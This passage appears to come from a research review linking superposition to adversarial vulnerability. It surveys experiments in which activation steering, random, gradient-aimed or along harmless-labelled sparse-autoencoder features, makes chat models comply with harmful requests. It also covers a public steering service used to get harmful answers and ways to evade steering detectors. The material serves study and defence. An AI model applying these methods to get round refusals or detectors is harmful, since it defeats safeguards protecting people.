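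### More features per dimension, more vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues were the first to measure how superposition affects robustness in these small networks. They allowed attacks of up to a tenth of the average input length. Gradient-based searches for attacks worked badly because the ReLU outputs zero about 99% of the time for very sparse inputs, which leaves no useful gradient. They instead used the weights to compute the strongest attack on each feature, then chose the most damaging one.

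Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data wouldn't remove the problem, since even with unlimited sparse data the best network of this kind still uses superposition. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of practical networks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks, each storing up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature occurs, from always to one time in ten, because rarer features lead to more superposition. They mostly used a more conventional attack, which adds a little noise to get around the gradient problem and then takes one step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features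 per dimension, and the correlation between the two was about 0.99 with the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had used.

The curve dips once, where the features form opposite pairs. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to combine. Vulnerability therefore depends on the pattern of overlaps as well as the number of features per dimension.

Changing how often features occur also changes the data on which the attacks are tested, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this works against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through. They also ran the experiment in reverse, making networks more robust and then measuring how they stored features. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs so that it learns to withstand them, with half of the training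 loss coming from attacked inputs and half from clean ones. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap in the ordinary network was twice that in the adversarially trained one.

Adversarial training could reduce superposition as a side effect while making the network robust in some other way. The robust networks were in fact often more robust than their features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features explains this, which is plausible given the dip. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition required training attacks of 80% of the input's length, far too large to count as small perturbations.

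In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examines which features a network drops under adversarial training. The test data contained 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even where ordinary training kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards brittle features and that superposition falls because the network has fewer features left to store.

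The set-up makes that outcome hard to avoid. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, which here is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attack that large can overwhelm any weak feature, and a network that drops the weak features loses almost no accuracy. The experiment shows that robustness can reduce superposition in the proposed way, but not that this happens in networks trained on real images.

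### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, we should be able to calculate them from the overlaps before running any search. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their task, each class has its own group of input numbers, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network maps the input to a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. Because the correct class can be recalculated after any change to the input, an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

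They prove that the best attack of a given length for raising class k over class j points along

W_eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W_e maps the input to the narrow layer and each w is the direction along which the network reads a class's score. This is Jᵀw from the earlier estimate, with the difference between two class directions in place of w. The formula holds for any linear network, including one without superposition, so it doesn't by itself show that superposition causes vulnerability. Superposition comes in because it determines what the formula gives. In these networks the input numbers for a class enter the narrow layer along roughly the direction from which the network reads that class. The best attack therefore changes each input in proportion to the overlap between its class direction and wₖ − wⱼ, even when the class has nothing to do with j or k.

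Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. In both networks class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has direction (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 follows (−1, 1). They differ only in class 3:

| | Direction of class 3 | Change to class 1 inputs | Change to class 2 inputs | Change to class 3 inputs | ‖Jᵀw‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0.71, 0.71) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
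| Network B | (0.71, −0.71) | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 2 |

In network A, class 3 overlaps equally with the other two classes, and the effects cancel. In network B, the attack changes the inputs for the uninvolved class more than those for either class it is meant to affect. The smallest internal change that flips the answer is the same in both networks because wₖ − wⱼ is the same. However, the smallest input change that flips the answer is about 71% as large in B as in A. Two networks that compress their inputs equally can therefore differ in how easily an input attack succeeds.

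Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the predictions. Their cosine similarity to the predictions, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.92 in a network with 90 classes and 30 dimensions to 0.97 in one with 6 classes and 2 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. Stevinson and colleagues also tried two attacks that use only the network's outputs. These scored 0.79 and 0.55 in the 90-class network, so an attacker without access to the internals can find part of the same weakness.

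The theory also offers an explanation of transfer, where an attack built on one network works on another. Rotating all the feature directions in a network together doesn't change their overlaps, so it doesn't change the best attack. Two networks trained separately should therefore share attacks if they arrange their features in the same pattern. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to occur together in the training data. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Making inputs occur in pairs raised the rate to 33%. When each class tended to occur together with its neighbours in a ring, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

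With as many dimensions as classes, the network gave every class a direction at right angles to the rest, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The task makes this less surprising, because a network that keeps all the class sums separate can classify every input correctly, and an attack that changes the correct answer doesn't count. A more informative control forced a single class to stay at right angles to the others while the rest remained in superposition. Attacks between the other classes then didn't change that class's inputs, as the theory predicts.

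Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes while keeping the layer width fixed. In a five-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with 20. Part of that fall may have a simpler cause, since with more classes the second-highest class score is usually closer to the highest.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers don't know all the features a real classifier uses, so they look for indirect signs of superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several versions of ResNet18, a modestly sized image classifier. Other researchers had adversarially trained these versions against attacks of different strengths. An autoencoder that can use only a fixed number of features at a time should reconstruct activations less well when the network packs more features into them. The autoencoders reconstructed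 activations better for more robust classifiers, which fits the idea that robust networks use less superposition.

Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they could think of nothing other than less superposition that would lower it, but robust networks might concentrate their activity in fewer directions, which would make the activations easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

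They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. At the last of the network's four stages, the average rose from 126 to 351 under an attack that takes many small gradient steps, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features at once. Under a single-step attack, the average at that stage reached only 128, although it rose more clearly at earlier stages. Attacks therefore do not always cause a large rise at the last stage. Such a rise might reflect how successful the attack was, or how far repeated optimisation had pushed the activations from natural ones.

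A different way of counting features gives a less tidy picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, work out each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and compute an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 8 when eight features have equal shares of the activation, but only about 1.5 when one has 93% and the other seven have 1% each. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. On toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

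Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised this number, though it should always lower it if superposition were simply the cause of vulnerability. The number as much as doubled in networks that had to tell only two classes apart, and fell by up to 60% in those with ten classes. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, and networks short of capacity by dropping them.

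This is strong evidence against the claim that robustness always requires fewer features. It is weaker evidence against interference as a cause of vulnerability, because F counts features without measuring how much their directions overlap. A network could add features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps, as with the opposite pairs in the toy networks. The count also depends on how the researcher trains the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing counts only under identical settings.

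Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by treating the classes themselves as the features. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and placed a narrow layer just before the class scores. For an attack that turns a truck into a car, the overlaps between classes at that layer predict how much the scores for uninvolved classes, such as horse and ship, should rise or fall. The researchers compared these predictions with how strongly the change in the pixels pushed each of those scores. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The accuracy figures come from a separate comparison in the same paper.

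| Width of narrow layer | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the layer widens, as the theory predicts. The correlation at width 2 is probably high partly because the layer has only two dimensions. Any move that raises the car score relative to the truck score then lies within 90 degrees of the predicted direction, so even a poorly aimed attack would affect the other classes in a partly similar way. The relationship still seems real, because the same trend appeared on three other image datasets and in two other kinds of network. One of those networks, a ResNet-50, kept its clean accuracy above 94% at every width.

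The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer cut the average overlap to a fifth and almost removed the predicted pattern, yet the classifier was about as easy to fool as before. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack hardly moved. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that a narrow layer doesn't simply make the network worse at everything. The figures also imply that attacks can succeed without overlaps between classes at the final layer. Interference in earlier layers might still be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

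Classes can also overlap without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers that had no such layer and varied the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices can thus produce the kind of geometry the theory describes. The explanation of why attacks transfer between networks may be less general. When the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on millions of images, accuracy came close to 100%, and the classes settled at roughly equal spacing in an order that differed from run to run. These networks therefore don't share the arrangement that would make attacks transfer.

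### Superposition and the older explanations

Researchers had proposed explanations for adversarial examples long before anyone connected them with superposition. One is linearity, which doesn't require features to overlap. If a score is a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values, an attacker can change it substantially by nudging each pixel slightly in the right direction. For an image of 3,072 numbers, with weights that average 0.1 in absolute value, changing every number by 0.01 moves the score by about 3.

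The calculation with 400 overlapping features has the same form, with features in place of pixels, so the two explanations are easy to combine. Stevinson and colleagues present theirs as a refinement of the linear account. Linearity explains why many tiny changes add up, and the overlaps determine which changes add up in a particular network. But a linear classifier with many inputs can be fragile without superposition, which is one reason to doubt that superposition is necessary for vulnerability.

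A bigger disagreement is over the role of brittle patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain patterns that predict the right label but that small perturbations can reverse. A classifier trained for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and an attacker can then reverse them. If this account is right, the vulnerability comes from the data and the training goal, and even a network that represented every feature without interference would have it.

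The main evidence for this view is an experiment in which researchers altered images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images correctly. It is hard to see how it could have learned anything useful from the alterations if they were meaningless side effects of the first network's internal arrangement. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack activates a mixture of individually useful features, so the altered images still carry real information. This would presumably require the new network to arrange its features much as the old one did. The transfer experiments suggest this is possible for networks trained on similar data, but nobody has shown that it explains the original result.

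Stevinson and colleagues suggest a way to join the two accounts. The same input pattern might be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, and brittle in a network where it overlaps with them. If interference is the main cause of vulnerability, giving a network more dimensions while keeping the data the same should help, but it should make little difference if brittle patterns are the main cause. In the task with sums, extra dimensions removed the vulnerability completely, but those data contain no brittle patterns, because every input is reliable evidence for its class. In the vision transformers, which were trained on real photographs, extra dimensions at the final layer changed almost nothing. That result favours the older account, or at least shows that interference between classes is not the main problem there.

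In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved whether deep networks in general need this mechanism to be vulnerable, or how often it operates in them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, which may be interference in a network with too few dimensions and a different weakness in another network.

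These attacks also all make small changes to lists of numbers. The budget argument depends on an attacker being able to change hundreds of features slightly, so it applies less directly to jailbreak prompts, which consist of discrete tokens.

No experiment has yet varied superposition throughout a real model and measured how its robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this, and adding a narrow layer before the class scores affects only one place in the network. The overlap penalty that Miller and colleagues used on Gemma is one candidate method, since it reduces overlap at a middle layer of a working language model without hurting its arithmetic. They did not attack the resulting models, but they call the effect on adversarial vulnerability a natural next question.

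## How large an internal change it takes to flip a language model

Researchers can calculate the smallest change that flips the output of a small network with known features. For a full-sized chat model, they have to change the activations and observe the effect. The results of these experiments seem to conflict. In some, shifting the activations in a random direction is enough to make a model stop refusing requests. In others, changes to the activations have little effect, or the model recovers from them partway through an answer.

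Activation lengths differ between models and layers, so a push is best measured by c, its length divided by the activation's length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so a random push turns the activation by about arctan c. Random pushes of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 2 times the activation's length turn it by about 27, 37, 45 and 63 degrees. They also lengthen it, but each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so the angle probably matters more.

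### Control without a limit on size

In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) set no limit on the size of the activation changes. He tested eight open models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of them trained to refuse requests. He gave each model a context of random tokens and chose a random sequence of tokens as the target. An optimiser then searched for changes to the activations of the first few context tokens, just after the embedding layer, that would make the model produce the target exactly.

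The longest target he could force in half of his attempts, t, grew in proportion to the number of tokens a whose activations he controlled:

t = κa

The constant κ was about 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and about 120 for one with 1.4 billion. An attacker who controlled a single token's activations in the larger model could therefore dictate more than 100 tokens of output. In the smaller model, the attack worked equally well with 100 tokens between the attacked token and the output, and it still dictated about eight tokens when the gap was 2,000.

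Fort attributed this to a mismatch between the dimensions of the input and the output. A classifier of small photographs may take in 3,072 numbers and choose among only ten classes. With so many directions to move in and so few classes, every other class is likely to have a region close to any given picture. A language model can also be treated as a classifier, with every possible continuation as a class, so longer targets mean vastly more classes. If this explanation is right, the number of dimensions an attacker can change should limit the length of the target they can force. Fort's experiments were consistent with this. The longest target was about half as long when he changed only half of the numbers in each activation, or when he made one perturbation work for two contexts at once.

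Fort also measured the attack in bits. In the 70-million-parameter model, one token's activation has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, and a choice among about 50,000 vocabulary entries takes 15.6 bits. Forcing 24.2 tokens fixes 378 bits, so the attacker controls about 22 bits of activation for each bit of output. This ratio stayed between 15 and 25 across five models of the same family but reached 49 in Microsoft's Phi-1. When Fort replaced input tokens instead, he needed about eight of them to force one output token, or eight bits of input for each bit of output. Changing one token's activation thus forced nearly 200 times as many output tokens as changing one input token, but it was no more efficient per bit. Fort used a simple search to find the replacement tokens, and a better one might have needed fewer.

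The comparison suggests that the two kinds of attack gain similar influence over the output for the amount of control they have, though it doesn't show that they use the same states or the same mechanism. It also doesn't establish what small changes can do, because Fort reports no limit on the length of his perturbations, so the optimiser could move an activation any distance. The figure of 100 tokens measures how much output an attacker can dictate, not how small a change can turn a refusal into an answer.

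### Random pushes and aimed ones

Later experiments fix the size of the push and count how often a chat model complies with harmful requests. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on 100 harmful requests, pushing at each layer in turn, for a total of 43,200 trials. They rescaled every push to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the activation. Because the squared length of a vector of d numbers is d(μ² + σ²), each push was exactly as long as the activation it changed. A random push of this length turns the activation by about 45 degrees, though Gu and colleagues call such perturbations "minor".

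Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 18% of the requests without a push, and to 42% with a random push at its most sensitive layer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did so for 11% and 33%. Gu and colleagues also report much higher rates, 92% and 77% for the same two models, which count a request as broken if a push at any layer works. This method gives each request many chances to break, because the smaller model has 32 layers and the larger one has 80. If each of 32 attempts had an independent 8% chance of success, 93% of requests would break at least once. In practice, the same requests broke at layer after layer, so chance does not fully explain the high rates. But testing more layers also creates more chances for a judging error to count as a break, and the language model that judged the answers agreed with human labels on only 79% of them in a test.

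Besides counting harmful answers, they measured how likely the model still found its original, unperturbed answer. The measure is the negative log-likelihood:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

If a push halves the probability of each token in a ten-token refusal, L rises by 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. Random pushes raised L in all four models plotted. L doesn't depend on a judge and can show that a refusal has weakened before it fails, but it doesn't distinguish a shift towards a harmful answer from a shift towards one that is merely different.

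The success rate depended on the direction of the push. Three random directions gave success rates of 42%, 56% and 65% at the most sensitive layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gu and colleagues then used gradients to aim a push of the same length at a compliant opening. This raised the success rate at the most sensitive layer from 41% to 82% in that model and from 45% to 74% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They also found that the most sensitive layer varied. It was among the later layers in two base models and nearer the middle in their chat versions, and it tended to move again after training meant to harden the model against such pushes.

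Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, used shorter pushes and far more directions. They chose c = 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. At these strengths the models still did well on a test of general knowledge, and Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy. They tested each of 1,000 random directions on 100 harmful requests that the models had always refused, applying it at the middle layer to every ordinary token of the prompt and the answer.

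On average, Llama complied in 4.6% of these trials and Qwen in 3.8%. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the effect as a rise from 0% to 1–13%, depending on the model and the prompt. The 13% is Llama's rate for fraud requests, while its rate for both sexual content and economic harm was 0.1%. Larger pushes raised compliance more. On one bomb-making request, Llama's rate reached 18% when the push was twice as long as the activation. Falcon's rate on that request peaked at 3% with c = 0.75, because stronger pushes made it produce nonsense, which the judge counted as safe.

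For the same Llama model, 4.6% is a better estimate of the effect of an arbitrary push than 42%. The 4.6% figure is an average over 1,000 directions at a fixed layer, while the 42% figure is from the best of 32 layers for a single random draw, with a push a third longer. Korznikov and colleagues also had a more reliable judge, since human readers confirmed 94 of 100 answers that it had marked as harmful. One answer that Gu and colleagues print as a success announces a guide but contains no instructions.

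### Harmless features

In practice, people often steer models with directions taken from a sparse autoencoder, whose features usually have a recognisable meaning, rather than with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 such features, again with c = 0.75, and measured an average compliance of 4.6%, the same as with random directions. The features that overcame the most refusals had harmless-sounding labels such as "brand identity".

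The equal averages slightly understate the effect of features, because the researchers added features at layer 19 and random directions at layer 16, and Llama is less sensitive in its later layers. When they tested both on the bomb-making request at the same layer and strength, features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random directions did.

They also report that 817 of the 1,000 features broke at least one refusal. A high count is expected, because the average success rate was 4.6% over 100 requests. If every feature had the same chance on each request and successes were independent, more than 99% of features would succeed at least once. The lower count means that some features break refusals much more often than others, and the worst broke 35. The number of features that broke at least five is uncertain, since the text gives 353 and a figure caption gives 668. Of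 1,000 random directions, 387 broke at least five, which makes 353 more plausible.

The 30 most harmful features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction (average cosine similarity 0.027). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering does more than suppress that direction, and suggest that it disturbs the earlier processing that produces a refusal. The measurement supports only part of this, because adding a vector at right angles to the refusal direction at one layer can still reduce what later layers add along that direction, and comparing the vectors where they enter the model can't detect that.

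A further experiment suggests that the successful random directions have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues combined several directions that had each worked on the same request and tested the resulting vector on the other 99 requests. At strengths chosen for the greatest effect, compliance rose from 5.7% with random vectors to 63.4% with the combined vector in Falcon3-7B, and it doubled to 50.4% in Llama-3.1-70B, although the effect on Qwen2.5-32B was much smaller. If the successful directions had been unrelated, combining them should have cancelled out whatever made each one work.

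This attack requires steering a model and reading its answers, but not access to its weights or gradients. Outsiders can rarely steer a model, but the interpretability company Goodfire ran a public service that let customers steer Llama-3.1-8B with labelled features. Korznikov and colleagues used it to get harmful answers by steering with the "brand identity" feature at the default settings.

### Strengths tuned for each model

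The highest success rates come from adjusting the strength of the intervention to each model. In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025) audited eight open models using two methods of finding a direction for jailbreaking. Universal steering intervenes at every layer, while representation engineering intervenes only at the layers identified as most influential. For each model and method, they looked for a strength high enough to stop the model from refusing but too low to make it produce gibberish, then tested it on 100 new harmful requests.

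| Model | Harmful answers, universal steering | Harmful answers, representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (4-bit) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

The chosen strengths ranged from 0.3 for the larger Llama model to 200 for GPT-oss-20B. Agarwal and colleagues take the low values as a sign that Llama models need less steering, but they did not scale the strengths to the length of the activations, so the gap doesn't show that breaking GPT-oss-20B takes hundreds of times as much relative change. The audit shows that these models comply within a range of strengths, but not how large a change those strengths make relative to the activations.

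GPT-oss-120B is the exception. It mostly refused at strengths up to 75 and mostly produced gibberish from 100 upwards, and it scored 0% because the search found no strength in between at which it complied. This is evidence that the model resists these two directions, but a third method might still work. Representation engineering also scored 0% on Phi4-14B, where universal steering obtained harmful answers to 55% of requests.

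In the table, larger models also seem easier to break, at least in the Llama and Qwen families. But Gu and colleagues, who held the relative size at 1, found somewhat lower rates for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion one. The effect of model size may depend on whether the attacker can tune the strength.

### Flat regions with steep edges

Other researchers start from ordinary text and ask how far an activation can move before anything changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded their activations A and B at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt while replacing its activation with a mixture:

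A + s(B − A)

For unrelated prompts, as s went from 0 to 1, the final activation hardly moved from its original value at first, then jumped, and then hardly moved again. The residual stream therefore seems to contain stable regions, in which the output stays nearly constant, separated by steep boundaries. When the prompts were the same sentence with endings of nearly the same meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the activation changed gradually, presumably because both prompts lay in one region.

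Models with random weights didn't show this pattern. It appeared during training and became sharper in larger models, up to the 7 billion parameters that Janiak and colleagues tested. They mention similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. They didn't express the distances relative to activation length. Their method has an advantage over random pushes because both ends of the path are activations that real prompts produce.

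The straight-line estimate of the smallest internal change, m/‖w‖, is unreliable in stable regions, because the slope inside a flat region gives little information about where its edge is. Suppose the model's preference for refusing has to fall by m = 2, and near the current activation it falls by only ‖w‖ = 0.1 per unit of distance. The estimate is then 20 units, but if a steep edge lies 3 units away, a push of just over 3 is enough.

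Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated an activation towards different directions without changing its length, usually at the second layer. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect near the end of the model passed a threshold. A rotation through an angle θ moves the activation by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length. In Gemma-2-9B, rotations of 20 to 30 degrees, or 0.35 to 0.52 of the activation's length, were enough to turn a neutral sentence into a story about poverty or about a woman.

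Their main question was whether models are more sensitive to features than to mixtures of features. Theory predicts that they should be. A network that computes with overlapping features has to remove the interference between them at each step, so it should ignore weak mixtures and react to a clear signal from a single feature. To test this, they fitted a curve to the edge of the flat region:

(x₁/b₁)ᵖ + (x₂/b₂)ᵖ = 1

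Here x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the push along two directions, and b₁ and b₂ are the sizes needed to reach the edge along each direction alone. When the two directions are put on the same scale, only the overall size of the push matters if p = 2. If p is larger, an even mixture of the two has to go further than either direction alone.

The median of p was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as male and female. It was also above 2 for features from a sparse autoencoder and for directions found by searching for large effects, but close to 2 for random directions and other controls. The result for contrasting prompts held in six models.

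The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to go about 5% further than either one alone, a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3). If the same rule held for a push spread evenly over 4,000 directions, as a random push roughly is, the factor would be 4,000^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.7. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it fits the finding that meaningful features broke slightly more refusals than random directions of the same size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that their directions are imperfect guesses at the model's real features, which would push the measured p towards 2. They also acknowledge that flat regions might have a cause other than error correction.

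### Basins for refusing and complying

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied what later layers do to a perturbed activation. They passed circles of activations of equal length through a few layers and measured where the layers squeezed neighbouring points together or pulled them apart. Natural activations sat in basins, where the layers squeezed points together, and ridges of stretching separated them. The stretching was strongest at about 90 degrees from a natural activation when the researchers moved away from it in random directions.

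They also inserted artificial activations with realistic statistics. At first these often shrank where natural activations grow, but after several more layers they grew at nearly the normal rate. Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation, but their proof concerns the point where the steering enters. If later layers move unusual activations back towards regions typical of natural activations, a state that no prompt can produce exactly may still lead to ordinary behaviour.

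In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction, one containing activations from a refusal and the other activations from a normal answer. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the later tokens' activations stayed in that basin without further steering. The push was stronger than is usual when steering every token, but they don't give its size relative to the activation. The demonstration covers one harmless question and moves the model from answering to refusing, so it doesn't establish how easily a single push could move a model from refusing to answering, as an attacker would want.

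They tested the idea more widely by steering Llama from English to Chinese. On web documents, a method that adjusted each push to land in the Chinese basin left 6.6% of tokens non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. The basins evidently help predict where a push should end, although a well-chosen fixed push does nearly as well.

### Resisting and detecting a push that continues

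A model can correct a change inside its layers without showing it in its output, but it can also detect from its own text that something has gone wrong. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering each answer towards an unrelated feature. In one case, with the steering on throughout, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

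Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 trials and improved it in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of trials. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues chose the steering strength so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average, and they don't report it relative to activation length. Recovery was most common slightly below that strength. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the model repeat itself.

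The model seems to detect the problem mostly by reading the text. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of a derailed answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, but only about half of the steered model's did. So steering makes the model less likely to notice the problem and less able to fix it.

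Having a relevant opening to continue from seems to only partly explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under continued steering, text after a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 after a relevant opening of the same length written by the unsteered model and 8.7 with no such opening. The correction might simply be more useful context than an ordinary opening, or it might trigger some internal resistance. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, a modest effect for a supposed mechanism. Asking the model in the prompt to notice when it wanders off topic had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 14.8%.

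None of these tests steered a model towards harmful answers. The 3.8% also includes only explicit corrections, so it excludes cases where a model returned to the topic without comment.

Training can make models much better at noticing interference, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, found that it didn't help them resist. They trained seven models to report when someone had inserted a concept into their activations and to name it. The best model detected 95.5% of insertions of concepts not used in training, with no false alarms when nothing had been inserted. But in one model that they tested with other kinds of vector, detection fell below 10% for vectors that pointed in a very different direction from the training vectors, so an attacker could probably avoid detection by choosing another direction.

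The researchers then steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Steering succeeded 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than in the original models. Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, which counted as a failure, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent.

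With steering, the trained Qwen model complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. But the training had already damaged its refusals, since without steering it complied with 23% of the requests, against 1% for the original. Steering added only about 10 to 14 points to the difference. The experiment is good evidence that detection doesn't automatically make a model resistant, but weaker evidence that detection itself makes a model easier to steer.

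### Where the results agree

The experiments are easier to compare side by side. Sizes are relative to the length of the activation.

| Direction of the push | Size | Where and for how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | Middle layer, every token | Llama-3.1-8B complied with 4.6% of harmful requests |
| Random | 1 | Most sensitive layer, during the answer | The same model complied with about 42% (18% without a push) |
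| Aimed with gradients | 1 | Most sensitive layer, during the answer | The same model complied with 82% |
| Towards poverty | 0.52 | Second layer | Gemma-2-9B wrote about poverty |
| Towards refusal | Not reported | First token of the response | Llama 3 8B refused a harmless question |
| Unrelated feature | Not reported | Every token of the answer | Llama-3.3-70B recovered openly in 3.8% of cases |

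The evidence for fragility is mostly consistent with the evidence for stability. A random push of 0.75 turns every activation by 37 degrees, yet Llama-3.1-8B still refused in more than 95% of trials and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. This is what one would expect if natural activations sit in basins whose edges are often much further away in random directions. The same result is worrying for a company that offers steering to the public, because a customer can try many directions and keep the ones that work. It is also worrying for anyone who steers a model for an innocent purpose and doesn't check its refusals afterwards.

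Direction explains another part of the difference. Aiming a push without lengthening it doubled its success rate in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear model, in which a refusal fails whenever the push's component along a single decisive direction is large enough, would predict an even larger gain. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random push of 0.75 times the activation's length typically has a component of about 0.75/64, or 1.2% of that length, along any one direction. A 4.6% failure rate would put the threshold at about 1.7 times that typical value, so a perfectly aimed push of only 2% of the activation's length would be enough.

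The flat regions make such a small figure doubtful. Random pushes may instead succeed by disturbing many parts of the computation at once, as Korznikov and colleagues suspect, although their combined vectors also succeed, which suggests a shared direction. Measuring compliance as an aimed push grows from 2% to 100% of the activation's length would help decide between these explanations, but Gu and colleagues report success rates for aimed pushes only at full length.

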